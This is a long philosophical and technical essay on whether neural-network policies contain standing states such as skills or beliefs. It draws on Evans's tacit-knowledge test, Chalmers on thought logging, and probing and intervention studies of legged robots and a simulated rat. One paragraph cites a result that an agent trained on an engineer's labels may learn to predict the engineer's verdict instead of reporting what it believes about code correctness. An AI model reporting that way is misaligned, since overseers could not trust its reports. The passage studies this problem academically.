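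The last step is the least secure. When a coach tells the fencer that she drops her hand before she lunges, she learns a fact, but it doesn't follow that the fact becomes part of her skill. It may only lead her to practise differently, and the practice may change something other than propositional knowledge. Pavese could plausibly reply that a skill that responds so regularly to reasons is unlikely to be a mere reflex. But some states may respond to practice and correction and be neither reflexes nor propositional knowledge.

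Pavese's account of practical representation makes the proposal more specific. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she models a practical way of thinking about a task on a computer program, which breaks a task down into the most basic operations a system can carry out and basic ways of combining them. A person who practically represents a lunge represents it as a combination of parts she can perform, and so she can perform the whole. On this account, the beginner at the swimming pool can pick out the stroke by pointing at it but lacks a way to break it down into movements he can make.

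It also partly answers Fridland's objection. Neil Levy has argued that the motor representations behind skilled movement are non-conceptual, which means roughly that a person can have them without the concepts needed to describe them. Pavese accepts that an intellectualist may need such representations as well as practical concepts. Motor representations can also break a task down into basic operations, at the level of the movement itself.

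On this view, skills can be dispositions and still depend on standing states. Pavese distinguishes two claims. The substantial claim, which she attributes to Ryle, is that skills are dispositions with no further basis in what a person knows or represents. The minimal claim, which is compatible with her own account, is that skills are dispositions that knowledge and representations may explain. The sleeping fencer would then be disposed to fence well because she has standing knowledge of how to do it. To confirm this, an examination of her brain would have to find a structure that divides a lunge into movements she can already make and determines how they fit together. If she had learned from her coach's correction of her lunge that afternoon, the examination should also find that this structure had changed.

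## What a standing state would be in a neural network

Someone looking for a skill in a brain or in a policy's weights needs a way to tell whether several abilities rest on one structure or each has its own. Gareth Evans proposed one in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981). He was writing about language, but his argument applies to any group of abilities that form a regular pattern, as a robot's often do.

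### A hundred sentences

Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates. Every sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are a hundred sentences. If the name "a" stands for John and the predicate "F" means "is bald", then "Fa" means that John is bald.

A philosopher could describe what a speaker of this language knows with a hundred axioms, one for each sentence, or with one axiom for each name, one for each predicate, and a rule for combining them. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning. W. V. Quine doubted that there is any fact about which of two equivalent theories a speaker follows if she can't state either, because everything she says fits both.

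Evans answered that the two theories describe speakers who differ internally. Like Armstrong, he thought every disposition has an underlying state. A speaker who fits the long list has a hundred such states, while one who fits the shorter theory has about twenty, each of which helps explain ten abilities. Her state for "a" helps her understand every sentence about John, and her state for "F" helps her understand every sentence about baldness.

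Wright (1986) contrasts this proposal with the view that speakers implicitly believe the axioms. On Evans's view, the axioms describe dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean, and a good theory has to match the causal structure of the states behind those dispositions.

What a speaker loses or learns can show which structure she has. A stroke that destroys one state makes a speaker with a hundred separate states lose one sentence, but if it destroys the state for "a" in a speaker with twenty states, she loses the ten sentences that contain "a". A speaker with twenty states who learns a new name from one sentence can immediately understand it with the other nine predicates.

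Evans did not count such a state as a belief. A person who believes that some food is poisonous can use that belief for many purposes, such as avoiding the food, warning a friend or poisoning an enemy. A rat that has learned to avoid the food may have a state that only makes it avoid the food. The speaker's state for "a" is more like the rat's, since it only helps her understand sentences. A robot could likewise have one state behind everything it does with mugs and still have no beliefs about mugs.

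Martin Davies developed the idea in *Tacit Knowledge and Semantic Theory* (1987). He required the structure of a theory to mirror the causal structure of the speaker. If the theory uses one axiom to derive the meanings of several sentences, one causal factor should underlie the speaker's understanding of them. In *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* (1991), he extended this to any process that turns inputs into outputs. He called a process causally systematic if the same mechanism produces all the transitions that fit a given pattern. Regular outputs are not enough, because a look-up table can produce those too. Davies argued that typical networks with distributed representations, in which many units together represent each thing, are not causally systematic.

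### A hundred tasks for a robot

Suppose a robot can perform ten manipulations, such as lifting, pushing and tipping, on each of ten objects. Its weights might contain a separate structure for each of these hundred tasks, or about twenty structures that the tasks share.

If damage hit one structure, the hundred-structure robot would lose one task, such as lifting the mug. Damage to the twenty-structure robot's mug structure would remove all ten mug tasks. If the damage also hit its lifting structure, it would lose 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 tasks, because lifting the mug depends on both. If damage removed ten of the hundred-structure robot's tasks at random, the chance that all ten would share an object or a manipulation, as the mug tasks do, is 20 divided by the number of ways to choose ten tasks from a hundred, or about 1 in 870 billion.

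The robots would also learn differently. A trainer could teach the twenty-structure robot all its tasks in 19 lessons. The first would introduce one object and one manipulation, and each of the other 18 would pair a new object with a familiar manipulation, or the reverse. The trainer could then test the robot on 81 tasks it had never practised. A hundred-structure robot would fail those tasks because it needs a lesson for each one.

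Real damage would be harder to interpret. All hundred tasks depend on the battery and the arm, so a common cause is informative only if its failure affects one family of tasks and spares the rest. Even then, that cause may not be part of the skill. If the mug is the only white object and damage to the early visual layers makes white things hard to see, all the mug tasks will fail together. A researcher could test for this by putting the mug in the robot's path during another task and checking whether the arm still steers around it.

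A network may also fall between Evans's two cases. Lifting a mug and lifting a glass might share a structure that lifting a book does not use, so the robot would have perhaps forty structures. It is therefore useful to ask how many tasks each structure supports.

### Can a network have separate beliefs?

Evans's test assumes that one state could fail while others went on working. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that some neural networks contain no such separate states. They were writing about beliefs as common sense understands them. Suppose Alice wants to send an e-mail and to see her research assistant. She believes that she can send the e-mail from her office and that her assistant is there, and she goes there. We ordinarily think that one of these beliefs might have caused the trip while the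 other played no part. That requires each belief to be a discrete state with its own content and effects.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network to judge sixteen statements, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. It had 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit, joined by 68 connections. They then trained another network of the same design on those sixteen statements plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed throughout. No group of connections held "Fish have eggs", and the two sets of weights shared no feature that corresponded to "Dogs have fur". Every connection seemed to take part in every answer, so it made no sense to ask which stored statement had caused a given output.

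They rejected the suggestion that a belief is a pattern of activation, because such patterns come and go, whereas Alice has her beliefs all night. A disposition to produce the pattern does last, but they denied that these dispositions are separate causes. They concluded that if human memory works like these networks, people have no beliefs of the kind that common sense describes.

The comparison of weights is weaker evidence than it looks. Reordering the four hidden units gives 24 different lists of weights for exactly the same function, so two networks can differ in nearly every connection and still work in the same way. Andy Clark made a related point in *Connectionist Minds* (1990), using NETtalk, a network that converts written English into speech sounds. Statistical analysis showed that the activation patterns of its hidden units formed clusters, with the vowels in one large cluster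 and the consonants in another. Copies of NETtalk trained from different starting weights had much the same clusters. Clark concluded that Ramsey, Stich and Garon had looked for discrete states at the wrong level of description. But the clusters are patterns of activation, so they are more direct evidence for recurring states than for stored ones.

Paul Smolensky, in *On the Projectable Predicates of Connectionist Psychology* (1995), looked for beliefs in the weights taken as a whole. In the simplest case, a single output unit answers "true" when w·x > θ, where x is the input for a statement, w is the list of weights and θ is a threshold. The weights that give this answer for "Dogs have fur" fill one region of the space of all possible weights, and "Fish have eggs" has a different region. A network that accepts both statements has weights in the overlap, so the two beliefs correspond to different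 facts about the same weights. Networks that accept "Dogs have fur" all have weights in its region. It is less clear that this gives them a common cause, since lying in the region may amount to no more than being disposed to answer "true".

Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel attacked the argument about causes in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology* (1994). They identified a hidden assumption, that whenever the connections storing one item are active, every other item stored in the same connections is active too. They constructed a network as a counterexample. Arithmetic with only two weights shows how the assumption can fail. Let one item be the response 6 to the input (1, 1), and another the response 2 to the input (1, −1). The weights (4, 2) store both:

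4 + 2 = 6 and 4 − 2 = 2

Changing the second response from 2 to 10 while keeping the first, to (1, 1), at 6 requires new weights of (8, −2), since 8 − 2 = 6 and 8 + 2 = 10. Both weights change, so one item can change without the other even though the two share every connection.

The example works because the two inputs are at right angles. If they overlapped, changing one item would also change the other, and in a trained network they may overlap a great deal. So Ramsey, Stich and Garon were right that stored items need not have their own connections, but the items could still have separate effects. To find out whether they do, a researcher has to change one item and measure what happens to the others.

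### Attitudes in activations and in weights

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes between *dispositional* and *occurrent* forms of attitudes such as beliefs and desires. His belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional because he has it even while he is asleep. A judgement he is actively making, such as that France has won more medals than Australia, is occurrent. He suggests that in a neural network, weights would encode dispositional attitudes and activations would encode occurrent ones.

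Dispositional attitudes would therefore be stored states, and a recurring state would be occurrent each time it appeared. A held state is harder to classify as dispositional or occurrent. The robot's activations encode the fact that the top drawer is locked, but until that information affects what the arm does, it is as inactive as the sleeper's belief about Paris.

Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a research goal, which means building a system that records an AI system's attitudes over time. In his toy example, a chess program's log lists the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes p arguably has a dispositional belief in "p or q" for every q. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only occurrent attitudes, or only the most significant ones.

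Dispositional attitudes seem harder to find, though he does not say so outright, and the length of the list is only part of the reason. A researcher can compare activations from steps when the gripper is holding something with activations from steps when it is not, but she cannot compare the weights this way. To learn whether a robot is disposed to treat mugs as breakable, she has to find inputs that bring out the disposition, or alter the weights and observe what changes.

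Chalmers discusses an experiment of the latter kind, in which Meng and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-J completes the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in". They found that activations in one middle layer were especially important for producing "Paris". Researchers can adjust that layer's weights until the model completes the sentence with "Rome". The edited model also advises people to fly to Rome if they want to see the tower. But given the words "Rome has a tower called", it does not produce "the Eiffel Tower". By Evans's standard, the edit changed a state that supports several abilities, but not all the abilities we would expect from someone who believed that the tower was in Rome.

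For a robot, it also matters whether a probe has found a belief-like state or a goal. A probe for "the drawer is open" might succeed because the policy represents the drawer as currently open, or because an open drawer is its goal. Chalmers observes that probes suit belief-like states and that it is not obvious how to extend them to goals.

Finding the right concepts may also not be enough to show how they are combined. Probes for "lift", "push", "mug" and "box" could all give positive results whether the instruction was to lift the mug and push the box or to lift the box and push the mug. Chalmers describes a method by Feng and colleagues for the same problem in language models. One probe identifies names, another identifies countries, and a "binding probe" determines which name goes with which country, so the researchers can recover, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. A robot with about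 twenty shared structures would also need some way to bind its objects to its manipulations, as the combining rule does in Evans's shorter theory.

According to Chalmers, philosophical theories of mental content mostly appeal to information, to use, or to both. An activation pattern represents mugs on the information criterion if it reliably occurs when there is a mug, and on the use criterion if it leads to behaviour directed at mugs. A case for a state with content therefore generally needs both a probe, which tests for information, and an intervention, which tests for use.

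### What a capable agent must contain

Researchers can also use an agent's abilities to work out what it must have learned, without looking inside it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem of this kind in *General agents contain world models*. The theorem conflicts with the idea, which they trace to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that an agent can behave intelligently without a model because the world can serve as its own model.

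The term "world model" has several meanings, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) mentions learned simulators and video generators among them. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate, P̂, of the true probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′. A network that represents only the current position on an Othello board would not have a world model in this sense, because a position is not an estimate of what each move leads to.

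The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent observes the state fully, the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and these probabilities never change. Every state must also be reachable from every other.

The agent is a deterministic policy that receives a goal along with its observations. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. For every goal up to some depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any policy could have, where δ is the failure rate. The proof requires this bound to hold for only n particular goals.

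For n greater than 1, the policy then determines an estimate whose error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose a wet mug slips from the gripper with probability P = 0.3. An agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 has an error of at most 0.068. At n = 11, the bound rises to 0.22. Long goals can compensate for frequent failure, so an agent with δ = 0.9, which may have only a tenth of the best possible success rate, still has a bound of 0.068 if n is 901. But if P is 0.001, the bound at n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.0047, nearly five times P, so a capable agent may have learned almost nothing about very unlikely outcomes.

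The proof recovers P by offering the agent choices. For the wet mug, the agent might choose between having at most k of 100 lifts end in a slip and having more than k do so. The goal is set up so that the agent's first action reveals its choice. An ideal agent pursues "more than k" while k is below 30 and switches to "at most k" when k reaches 30, which gives a slip probability of 30 out of 100. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, and the bound limits the resulting error.

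Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the competence assumption. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. A robot's surroundings are vastly larger, but the experiment suggests that the result does not depend on competence at every goal.

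The theorem does not cover agents that need to succeed only at goals their next action must achieve. Such an agent can perform perfectly without having learned a world model. Richens and colleagues prove this by constructing an agent whose choices would be optimal whatever the transition probability was. A robot policy that only has to produce the right next movement therefore falls outside the theorem. So does a walking policy with a single fixed objective, because nobody can test it with new goals. The original proof also leaves out agents that observe only part of their surroundings, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to them and shows that less general agents also contain enough information for a model.

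The procedure uses only the agent's choices, which is the most important point for probing. Those choices depend on the policy's activations, so the information must affect the activations somehow, but there may be no single step at which a probe can read the probability of a slip. It may be recoverable only from the agent's responses to many different goals. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

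The theorem holds for any architecture, including an enormous look-up table that lists the right action for every history and goal. The procedure would recover the same probabilities from that table as from a policy with a compact model inside. The theorem therefore can't settle Evans's question of whether many abilities have a common cause.

Whether the result shows that the agent has beliefs about its world depends on what a belief is. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, distinguish representationalist theories, which focus on internal representations, from dispositionalist theories, which define belief by its relation to behaviour. A dispositionalist could accept the agent's pattern of choices as good evidence of belief, but a representationalist would still want to know what produces it.

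### Three tests

These arguments suggest three tests for a standing state: whether it is a common cause of several abilities, whether the policy reuses it across situations, and whether changing it has the effect we would predict.

To test for a common cause, a researcher damages a candidate structure and measures the effect on every task. For the robot with a hundred tasks, damaging a structure for the mug should affect the ten mug tasks much more than the other ninety. Equal damage elsewhere in the network should not produce the same pattern. Damaging weights this way is the most direct of the tests for a stored state. Deleting a pattern of activations gives weaker evidence, because it shows only that the tasks share something while the policy is running.

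Reuse distinguishes a recurring state from a set of patterns that happen to accompany similar behaviour. To check for reuse, a researcher can train a probe for "the target is the mug" on nine manipulations and test it, without retraining, on the tenth. For a held state, such as the fact that the drawer is locked, she can train the probe on activations from shortly after the failed pull and test it on activations from thirty steps later.

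The new situations have to distinguish the proposed state from others that would also fit the training data. If every mug in the training data was red, a probe that works on another red mug may have found a state for red things rather than for mugs. Friedl and colleagues analyse a similar ambiguity in an agent trained to say whether computer code is correct, with a human engineer's labels, all of them right, as feedback. The agent could learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say, and the two differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. They prove that training based only on behaviour cannot guarantee that an agent reports what it believes, even if the feedback is perfect. Anyone probing such an agent needs examples that the engineer would get wrong.

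An intervention should have the effect the researcher specified in advance. If she replaces the "mug" pattern with the "box" pattern while the instruction is to lift the mug, the arm should lift the box. The same replacement should make the arm push or tip the box when the instruction is to push or tip the mug. A random change of the same size should not redirect the arm to the box.

Richens and colleagues warn that such experiments may be circular, because expecting an agent to behave sensibly after an edit assumes that it has a causal model of its world. This would be a serious problem for a proof that relied on the assumption, but an experiment can show that the assumption is false, for example if the arm freezes or misses both objects. The reasoning becomes circular only if researchers dismiss those results as failed edits and count the rest.

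A policy may pass one test and fail another. Suppose that the robot has a different "mug" pattern for each manipulation. Replacing the pattern for lifting would make the arm lift the box, as predicted, but the same edit would do nothing when the instruction was to push. The researcher would have found a state that the policy uses for lifting mugs, and would need to find nine more to explain the robot's other actions with mugs.

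## Walking robots and a simulated rat

Roboticists call a legged robot blind if it walks without cameras or any other sensor that measures the ground ahead. It receives only readings from its own body, such as joint angles, joint speeds and torso tilt. No single reading measures a flight of stairs, so if the robot climbs one reliably, its policy may be encoding something beyond its immediate input.

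### Feeling the ground through the legs

In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) built a blind controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal. The robot walked through mud, snow and undergrowth, although the controller had been trained in simulation only on rigid ground.

Training had two stages. First, a teacher policy learned by reinforcement in a simulator that supplied facts a real robot can't measure, such as the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the friction, and which feet were in contact. The teacher compressed these facts into 64 numbers, called an embedding, and combined them with the body readings to choose an action. A student policy then learned to imitate the teacher from body readings alone. The robot runs the student policy, which learned from reward only indirectly, through the teacher.

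At each time step, the student receives the last two seconds of readings as 100 snapshots. If the left front foot hits a step while swinging forward, the leg stops earlier than it would on flat ground, which changes the joint readings. Those readings stay in the student's window long enough to affect the next swing, whereas a policy that received only current readings would lose them as soon as the leg moved on. On flat ground, the robot lifted this foot at most 12.9 cm. After the foot hit a step 16.8 cm high, the robot lifted it by up to 22.5 cm.

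Lee and colleagues also trained students with shorter windows, down to a single reading. Window length mattered little on even slopes, but students with short windows often failed at steps, especially when the hind legs reached a step that the front legs had met some time before. But even the student with the longest window has no held state, because it keeps only a buffer of readings.

To find out what the student encoded, the researchers froze it and trained a small nonlinear decoder to recover the simulator's hidden facts from its embedding. When a foot hit a step, the decoder's estimates of the ground height ahead and of its own uncertainty both rose. On a wet whiteboard, the estimated friction fell as soon as the first foot slipped, then rose again about two seconds after the robot returned to normal ground. The window is also two seconds long, so the low estimate may have lasted only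 while the slippery readings remained in it.

Lee and colleagues call the decoder's success a strong indicator that the policy builds an internal representation of its environment and uses it to make decisions. But the student was trained to match the teacher's embedding as well as its actions, and the teacher computed that embedding entirely from terrain, contact and force data. Training therefore pushed the student to encode what the decoder later recovered. The decoder also received the current body readings, which may account for some of its accuracy.

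There is some evidence that the policy uses information in the embedding. Lee and colleagues measured how sensitive the commanded foot height was to each past reading, and found that readings from the collision still had a strong influence while the robot stepped up. Apart from some very recent readings, information about the past can reach the action only through the embedding, so its 64 numbers must hold something about the collision that affects the foot. This could be the height of the step, or only that a foot got stuck. Changing the decoded height in the embedding and checking whether the foot rises to match would help distinguish the two.

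The study therefore bears mainly on reuse, one of the three tests for a standing state (the others are common cause and predicted effect). One decoder gave sensible estimates on steps, on the whiteboard and in dense vegetation.

### A network trained to retain the terrain

A recurrent policy can carry information from past readings in its hidden state, so it doesn't need a window of them as input. In *SleepWalking*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a blind humanoid whose policy contains an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. The policy's input includes the robot's target velocity, but not its actual linear velocity or any information about the terrain.

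Reward was only part of the training. A second network, attached to one of the policy's inner layers, tried to reconstruct what the simulator would report one step later: the robot's true velocity, its body readings without noise, and the height of the ground at 54 points. The training algorithm minimised a combined loss,

L = L_reward + λ L_reconstruction,

where λ sets the weight of the second term. Reconstruction errors changed the weights of the policy's own recurrent layer, so training directly encouraged that layer to keep information about velocity and terrain. The finished robot runs without the reconstruction network.

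Pan and colleagues then froze the policy and fitted ridge regressions, which are linear probes with a penalty on large weights, to three successive layers. The first was the layer that the reconstruction network reads, and the other two lie between it and the action. They tested the probes in environments that they had not used for fitting, and scored them by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean).

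A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average. Each quantity had two versions, the true value from the simulator and the value from the reconstruction network. The scores below are for the last layer before the action.

| Quantity | True value | Reconstructed value |
|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity of the body | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Angular velocity of the body | 0.46 | 0.59 |
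| Joint velocity | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Forward slope of the ground | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Ground heights | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The increase in R² from 0.76 to 0.88 for linear velocity is therefore a difference between two targets at the same layer, not an improvement between layers. The typical error is about half of the velocity's standard deviation at an R² of 0.76 (√0.24 ≈ 0.49) and about a third at 0.88 (√0.12 ≈ 0.35).

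The reconstructed values are understandably easier to read, because they are calculated from the policy's activations, whereas the true values also depend on things the policy could not detect. The gap is especially large for ground heights, where the reconstructions tend to smooth the sharp edge of a stair into something like a ramp.

Pan and colleagues stress that the information is still present in the last two layers, which the reconstruction error did not train directly. Probes on untrained copies of those layers and on the raw input would make this more convincing. A robot that follows its commands well moves at roughly the commanded velocity, so a probe could estimate its velocity from the command alone.

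They also tracked the reconstructed slope over time as the robot met a staircase. When a foot first struck a stair, the estimate rose to 0.175 radians, while the true slope was about 0.3. Within half a second, the estimate overshot to more than 0.5 radians. It moved towards the true value only after the robot had a foot firmly on the first step, a second after the collision.

An estimate that builds up over several contacts looks like a held state, since the LSTM carries information from one contact to the next. But each contact on a staircase also provides new evidence. A stricter test would be whether, on a flat landing between two flights, a probe could still read the height of the steps the robot had just climbed.

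These results show that a policy can be trained to encode velocity and terrain, and that linear probes can still read both close to the action output. They don't show that training on reward alone would produce the same encoding. Pan and colleagues did train the same recurrent policy without the reconstruction loss, and it earned less reward and progressed to less difficult terrain, but they compared the two policies by their training curves, not by probing them. The reward-only policy may encode the terrain less well, or encode it in a form that it uses less well.

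A feed-forward policy that received only the current readings peaked at an average terrain level of 4.15, against 5.54 for the full method and 5.89 for a recurrent policy that received a map of ground heights. A blind robot can evidently walk on rough ground without any memory of the terrain, so doing so is not enough to show that a policy has one.

### Clusters without terrain labels

Radosavovic, Kamat and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, studied a policy that was not trained to reconstruct the terrain. Their blind humanoid robot walked more than four miles of hiking trails near Berkeley. The policy is a transformer that receives a window of 16 time steps, about a third of a second. They first trained it to predict the next sensor readings and actions in records of walking on flat ground, then trained it with reinforcement learning on uneven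 ground.

The activations of the network's last hidden layer on six types of terrain formed six clear groups, one for each terrain, when plotted with t-SNE, a method that tries to place similar activations close together in two dimensions. The training had not supervised these representations.

The grouping may come from the way the robot moves. Radosavovic and colleagues found that its hip and knee angles over a stride differ between flat, uphill and downhill ground. The readings that enter the network therefore differ too, and a plot of the raw readings might show similar groups. Comparing two surfaces on which the robot walks in nearly the same way would be a better test for a representation of terrain. Sand and a hard trail may be such a pair, since the hip followed the same path on both, but with more torque on sand.

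The plot shows only that activations differ between terrains, which is not enough to pass any of the three tests.

### Getting a backflip from a forward walker

*Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method that changes a network's activations. The method follows experiments in which neuroscientists stimulated different places in the motor cortex of monkeys and observed which movements resulted. For each aspect of a robot's movement, such as turning rate or forward speed, it looks for a single matching unit in the network and then sets that unit's activation to a chosen value.

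To find the units, the researchers run a trained policy for five episodes and record every unit's output along with the robot's movements. They then apply a Fourier transform to short, overlapping stretches of each record. The result is a spectrogram, which gives the strength of each frequency at each point in time. For a movement s, the method selects the unit z that minimises

‖SG(z) − SG(s)‖,

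averaged over the episodes, where SG stands for the spectrogram. A spectrogram ignores where in its cycle a signal is, so a unit can match a movement even if it peaks slightly earlier.

The timing within the cycle is used afterwards, to decide whether to push the unit up or down. If p is the average phase difference between unit and movement, the method computes

ρ = 1 − |2p| / π.

The correlation ρ is 1 when the two rise and fall together, and −1 when one rises as the other falls. The researchers multiply ρ by a strength, which they usually choose by trying several values and watching the robot.

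The matching step is weak evidence by itself. It always returns a best unit, even if no unit is closely related to the movement, and many things in a walking robot repeat at the rhythm of its stride. Neuroscientists have a similar problem with single cells. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025), a review of how brains control movement, notes that individual cells respond to varied mixtures of movement variables and time, which makes it hard to say what any one cell computes. The case for Policy Dissection therefore depends on what happens when someone forces the units to chosen values.

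In simulation, the two-legged robot Cassie had learned only to move forward. A person at a keyboard could make it crouch, jump, sidestep and do a backflip by overriding the activations of selected units. In another experiment, people steered a blind four-legged robot around trees. It went more than two and a half times as far as it did alone, and nearly as far as a policy that had trained among the trees with vision.

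The most precise experiment used an ANYmal robot whose policy had learned to follow turning commands. Li and colleagues set the command to zero and let an automatic controller adjust the turning unit until the robot faced a target direction. The robot tracked the target about as accurately as it did with ordinary commands. The result does well on the test of predicted effect, because the researchers specified the direction in advance and the robot's response was graded. It would be stronger if they had also pushed random units equally hard for comparison.

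Such an experiment may reveal a stored skill or create a new one, depending on the skill. Even a robot that has learned only to walk forward has to correct its heading when it drifts, so its weights must already support some turning. Forcing the turning unit probably prolongs one of these corrections, in which case the experiment reveals an ability that the policy had used only in small amounts.

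The backflip needed much more help from people. Li and colleagues describe it as an increase in height, pitch and knee force, and they forced the three corresponding units at the same time. If the knees push unevenly, the robot begins to roll, and they may need to force a further unit to cancel the roll. People chose this combination, tuned its strength and decided when to press the key. According to Pavese, someone who knows how to do a backflip has a representation that divides it into movements she can already make, but here the researchers supplied that division.

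Still, the researchers only held a few units at chosen values, and the rest of the network turned those values into coordinated commands for the joints. If they had set every motor command themselves, we would have learned nothing about the policy from the backflip. The less an experimenter has to specify, the more of the skill must come from the weights. The policy seems to have stored some parts of a backflip, which the researchers put together. To see how much their choice of units mattered, one could give randomly chosen units the same amount of tuning and count how often they produce a recognisable skill.

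Forcing a unit also shows only that it can make the robot turn, not that it normally does. To test for a common cause, researchers would have to silence the unit instead.

### Four tasks for a simulated rat

In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) both silenced units and compared several tasks. They built a simulated rat with a camera on its head, sensors for its posture and 38 controllable degrees of freedom. A single policy learned to jump over gaps in a corridor, collect orbs in a maze, escape from a hilly bowl, and touch an orb twice with a forepaw, 800 milliseconds apart. The policy received no signal identifying the task, so it had to infer the task from the camera image. They trained it by reinforcement and, on the bowl task, weakly encouraged it to imitate a specialist policy.

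The network has two recurrent parts. The first, called the core, learns to predict future reward. The second consists of one to three policy layers, which receive the core's output and produce the movements. Merel and colleagues recorded both parts and compared them using representational similarity analysis. They sorted moments of behaviour into 50 clusters, averaged the network's activity within each, and calculated how similar every pair of averages was. If two layers have a similar pattern of similarities, they organise behaviour in a similar way, even if their individual units differ.

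The networks controlling the simulated rat had two classes of representation. Activity in the core differed clearly between tasks and typically changed over one to ten seconds, which is consistent with the core representing the strategy for a particular task. Activity in the policy layers changed within fractions of a second and was more alike across tasks whenever the rat did the same thing, such as running. During a run, these layers' units became active in a sequence that was largely the same across tasks. Such sequences trace loops through the space of possible activations, as repeated movements do in other recurrent controllers. Networks with only one policy layer shared more of their representations between tasks, perhaps because they had less room for separate versions.

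The design accounts for part of this division. The core learned only from predicting reward, so its training did little to make it encode the details of a stride. The sharing in the policy layers is more informative, because nothing required the network to control running the same way in a corridor and a maze. It is good evidence of a recurring state, though the state is a sequence of activations rather than one fixed pattern. However, the policy layers also receive the body readings directly, and similar strides produce similar readings, which may explain some of the sharing.

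Merel and colleagues ran the silencing experiment on the task of touching an orb twice. They ranked units by how much their activity changed during a behaviour, such as the spinning jump that one version of the rat used to reach the orb, and then silenced groups of units by holding them at their average values. Silencing 64 units in the final policy layer disrupted the jump. When they silenced core units instead, the rat still jumped but sometimes missed the orb. This fits the idea that the core directs movements and the policy layers carry them out. But 64 units are half of the final policy layer, which is the closest to the motor output, so silencing them might disrupt almost any movement. To pass the test of common cause, silencing the units would have to impair spinning in the maze as well, while leaving running mostly intact.

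The researchers also tried to produce behaviour by replaying activity. They averaged the activity recorded during a natural behaviour, such as a spin, and wrote it back into the network's memory cells step by step. This sometimes made the rat spin during the two-touch task, as it often does when searching the maze. Replay worked more reliably in layers closer to the motor output. In the core, it rarely caused spins but did cause occasional dashes like those the rat makes when looking for orbs.

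Whether replay worked depended on the rat's posture and on what it was doing at the time. This counts against the idea that the network stores a spin as a fixed recording that plays from any starting point. The same activity can lead to different movements in different postures, so a network that spins reliably has to adjust its activity to the body. The experiment only partly passes the test of predicted effect, because replay produced the right movement only some of the time and the researchers could not say exactly when it would.

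Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues compared a later simulated rat with living ones in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (2024). They trained its network by reinforcement learning to reproduce the recorded movements of real rats, then used the network's activations to predict activity in the rats' motor cortex and sensorimotor striatum. The activations predicted this activity better than any measured feature of the rats' movements did. This suggests that the network and the brain encode something similar about how to control a body, which the movements alone do not reveal. But because predicting brain activity from activations is a form of probing, the result shows only that the network and the brain share information during movement. It does not show how either stores the ability to move when the body is still.

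## Controllers with recurrent memory and feedback from the body

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995) that a device can control something without representing it. His example was the centrifugal governor, which James Watt adapted to keep steam engines turning at a steady speed. The engine turns an upright spindle that carries two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the valve that admits steam. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens again.

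A computer could do the same job by measuring the engine's speed, comparing it with a target, calculating a correction and moving the valve. It would need numbers that stand for the speed and the correction. The governor has no such steps, and its arms simply follow a law of motion:

θ″ = (nω)² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r θ′

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, ω is the engine's speed, n is the gearing between engine and spindle, l is the length of the arms, g is gravity and r is friction. The engine's speed depends on the valve, and therefore on θ.

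Van Gelder gave two reasons against saying that the angle of the governor's arms represents the speed. The first is that the two match only once the arms have settled. At a steady speed, the arms settle where cos θ = g / (l(nω)²), where g is gravitational acceleration, l is the arm length and nω is the spindle speed. For arms 30 cm long, that is 48° when the spindle turns at 7 radians per second and 59° when it turns at 8. If the load on the engine suddenly drops and the spindle speeds up from 7 to 8, the arms will still be near 48° for a moment. The second reason is that the angle and the speed continuously change each other, and he thought "representation" was too simple a word for that relation.

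William Bechtel answered in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that the arms' angle does represent the engine's speed, because the valve mechanism uses the angle as a stand-in for it. The engine's rotation cannot set the valve directly, so the spindle and arms convert it into a form that can.

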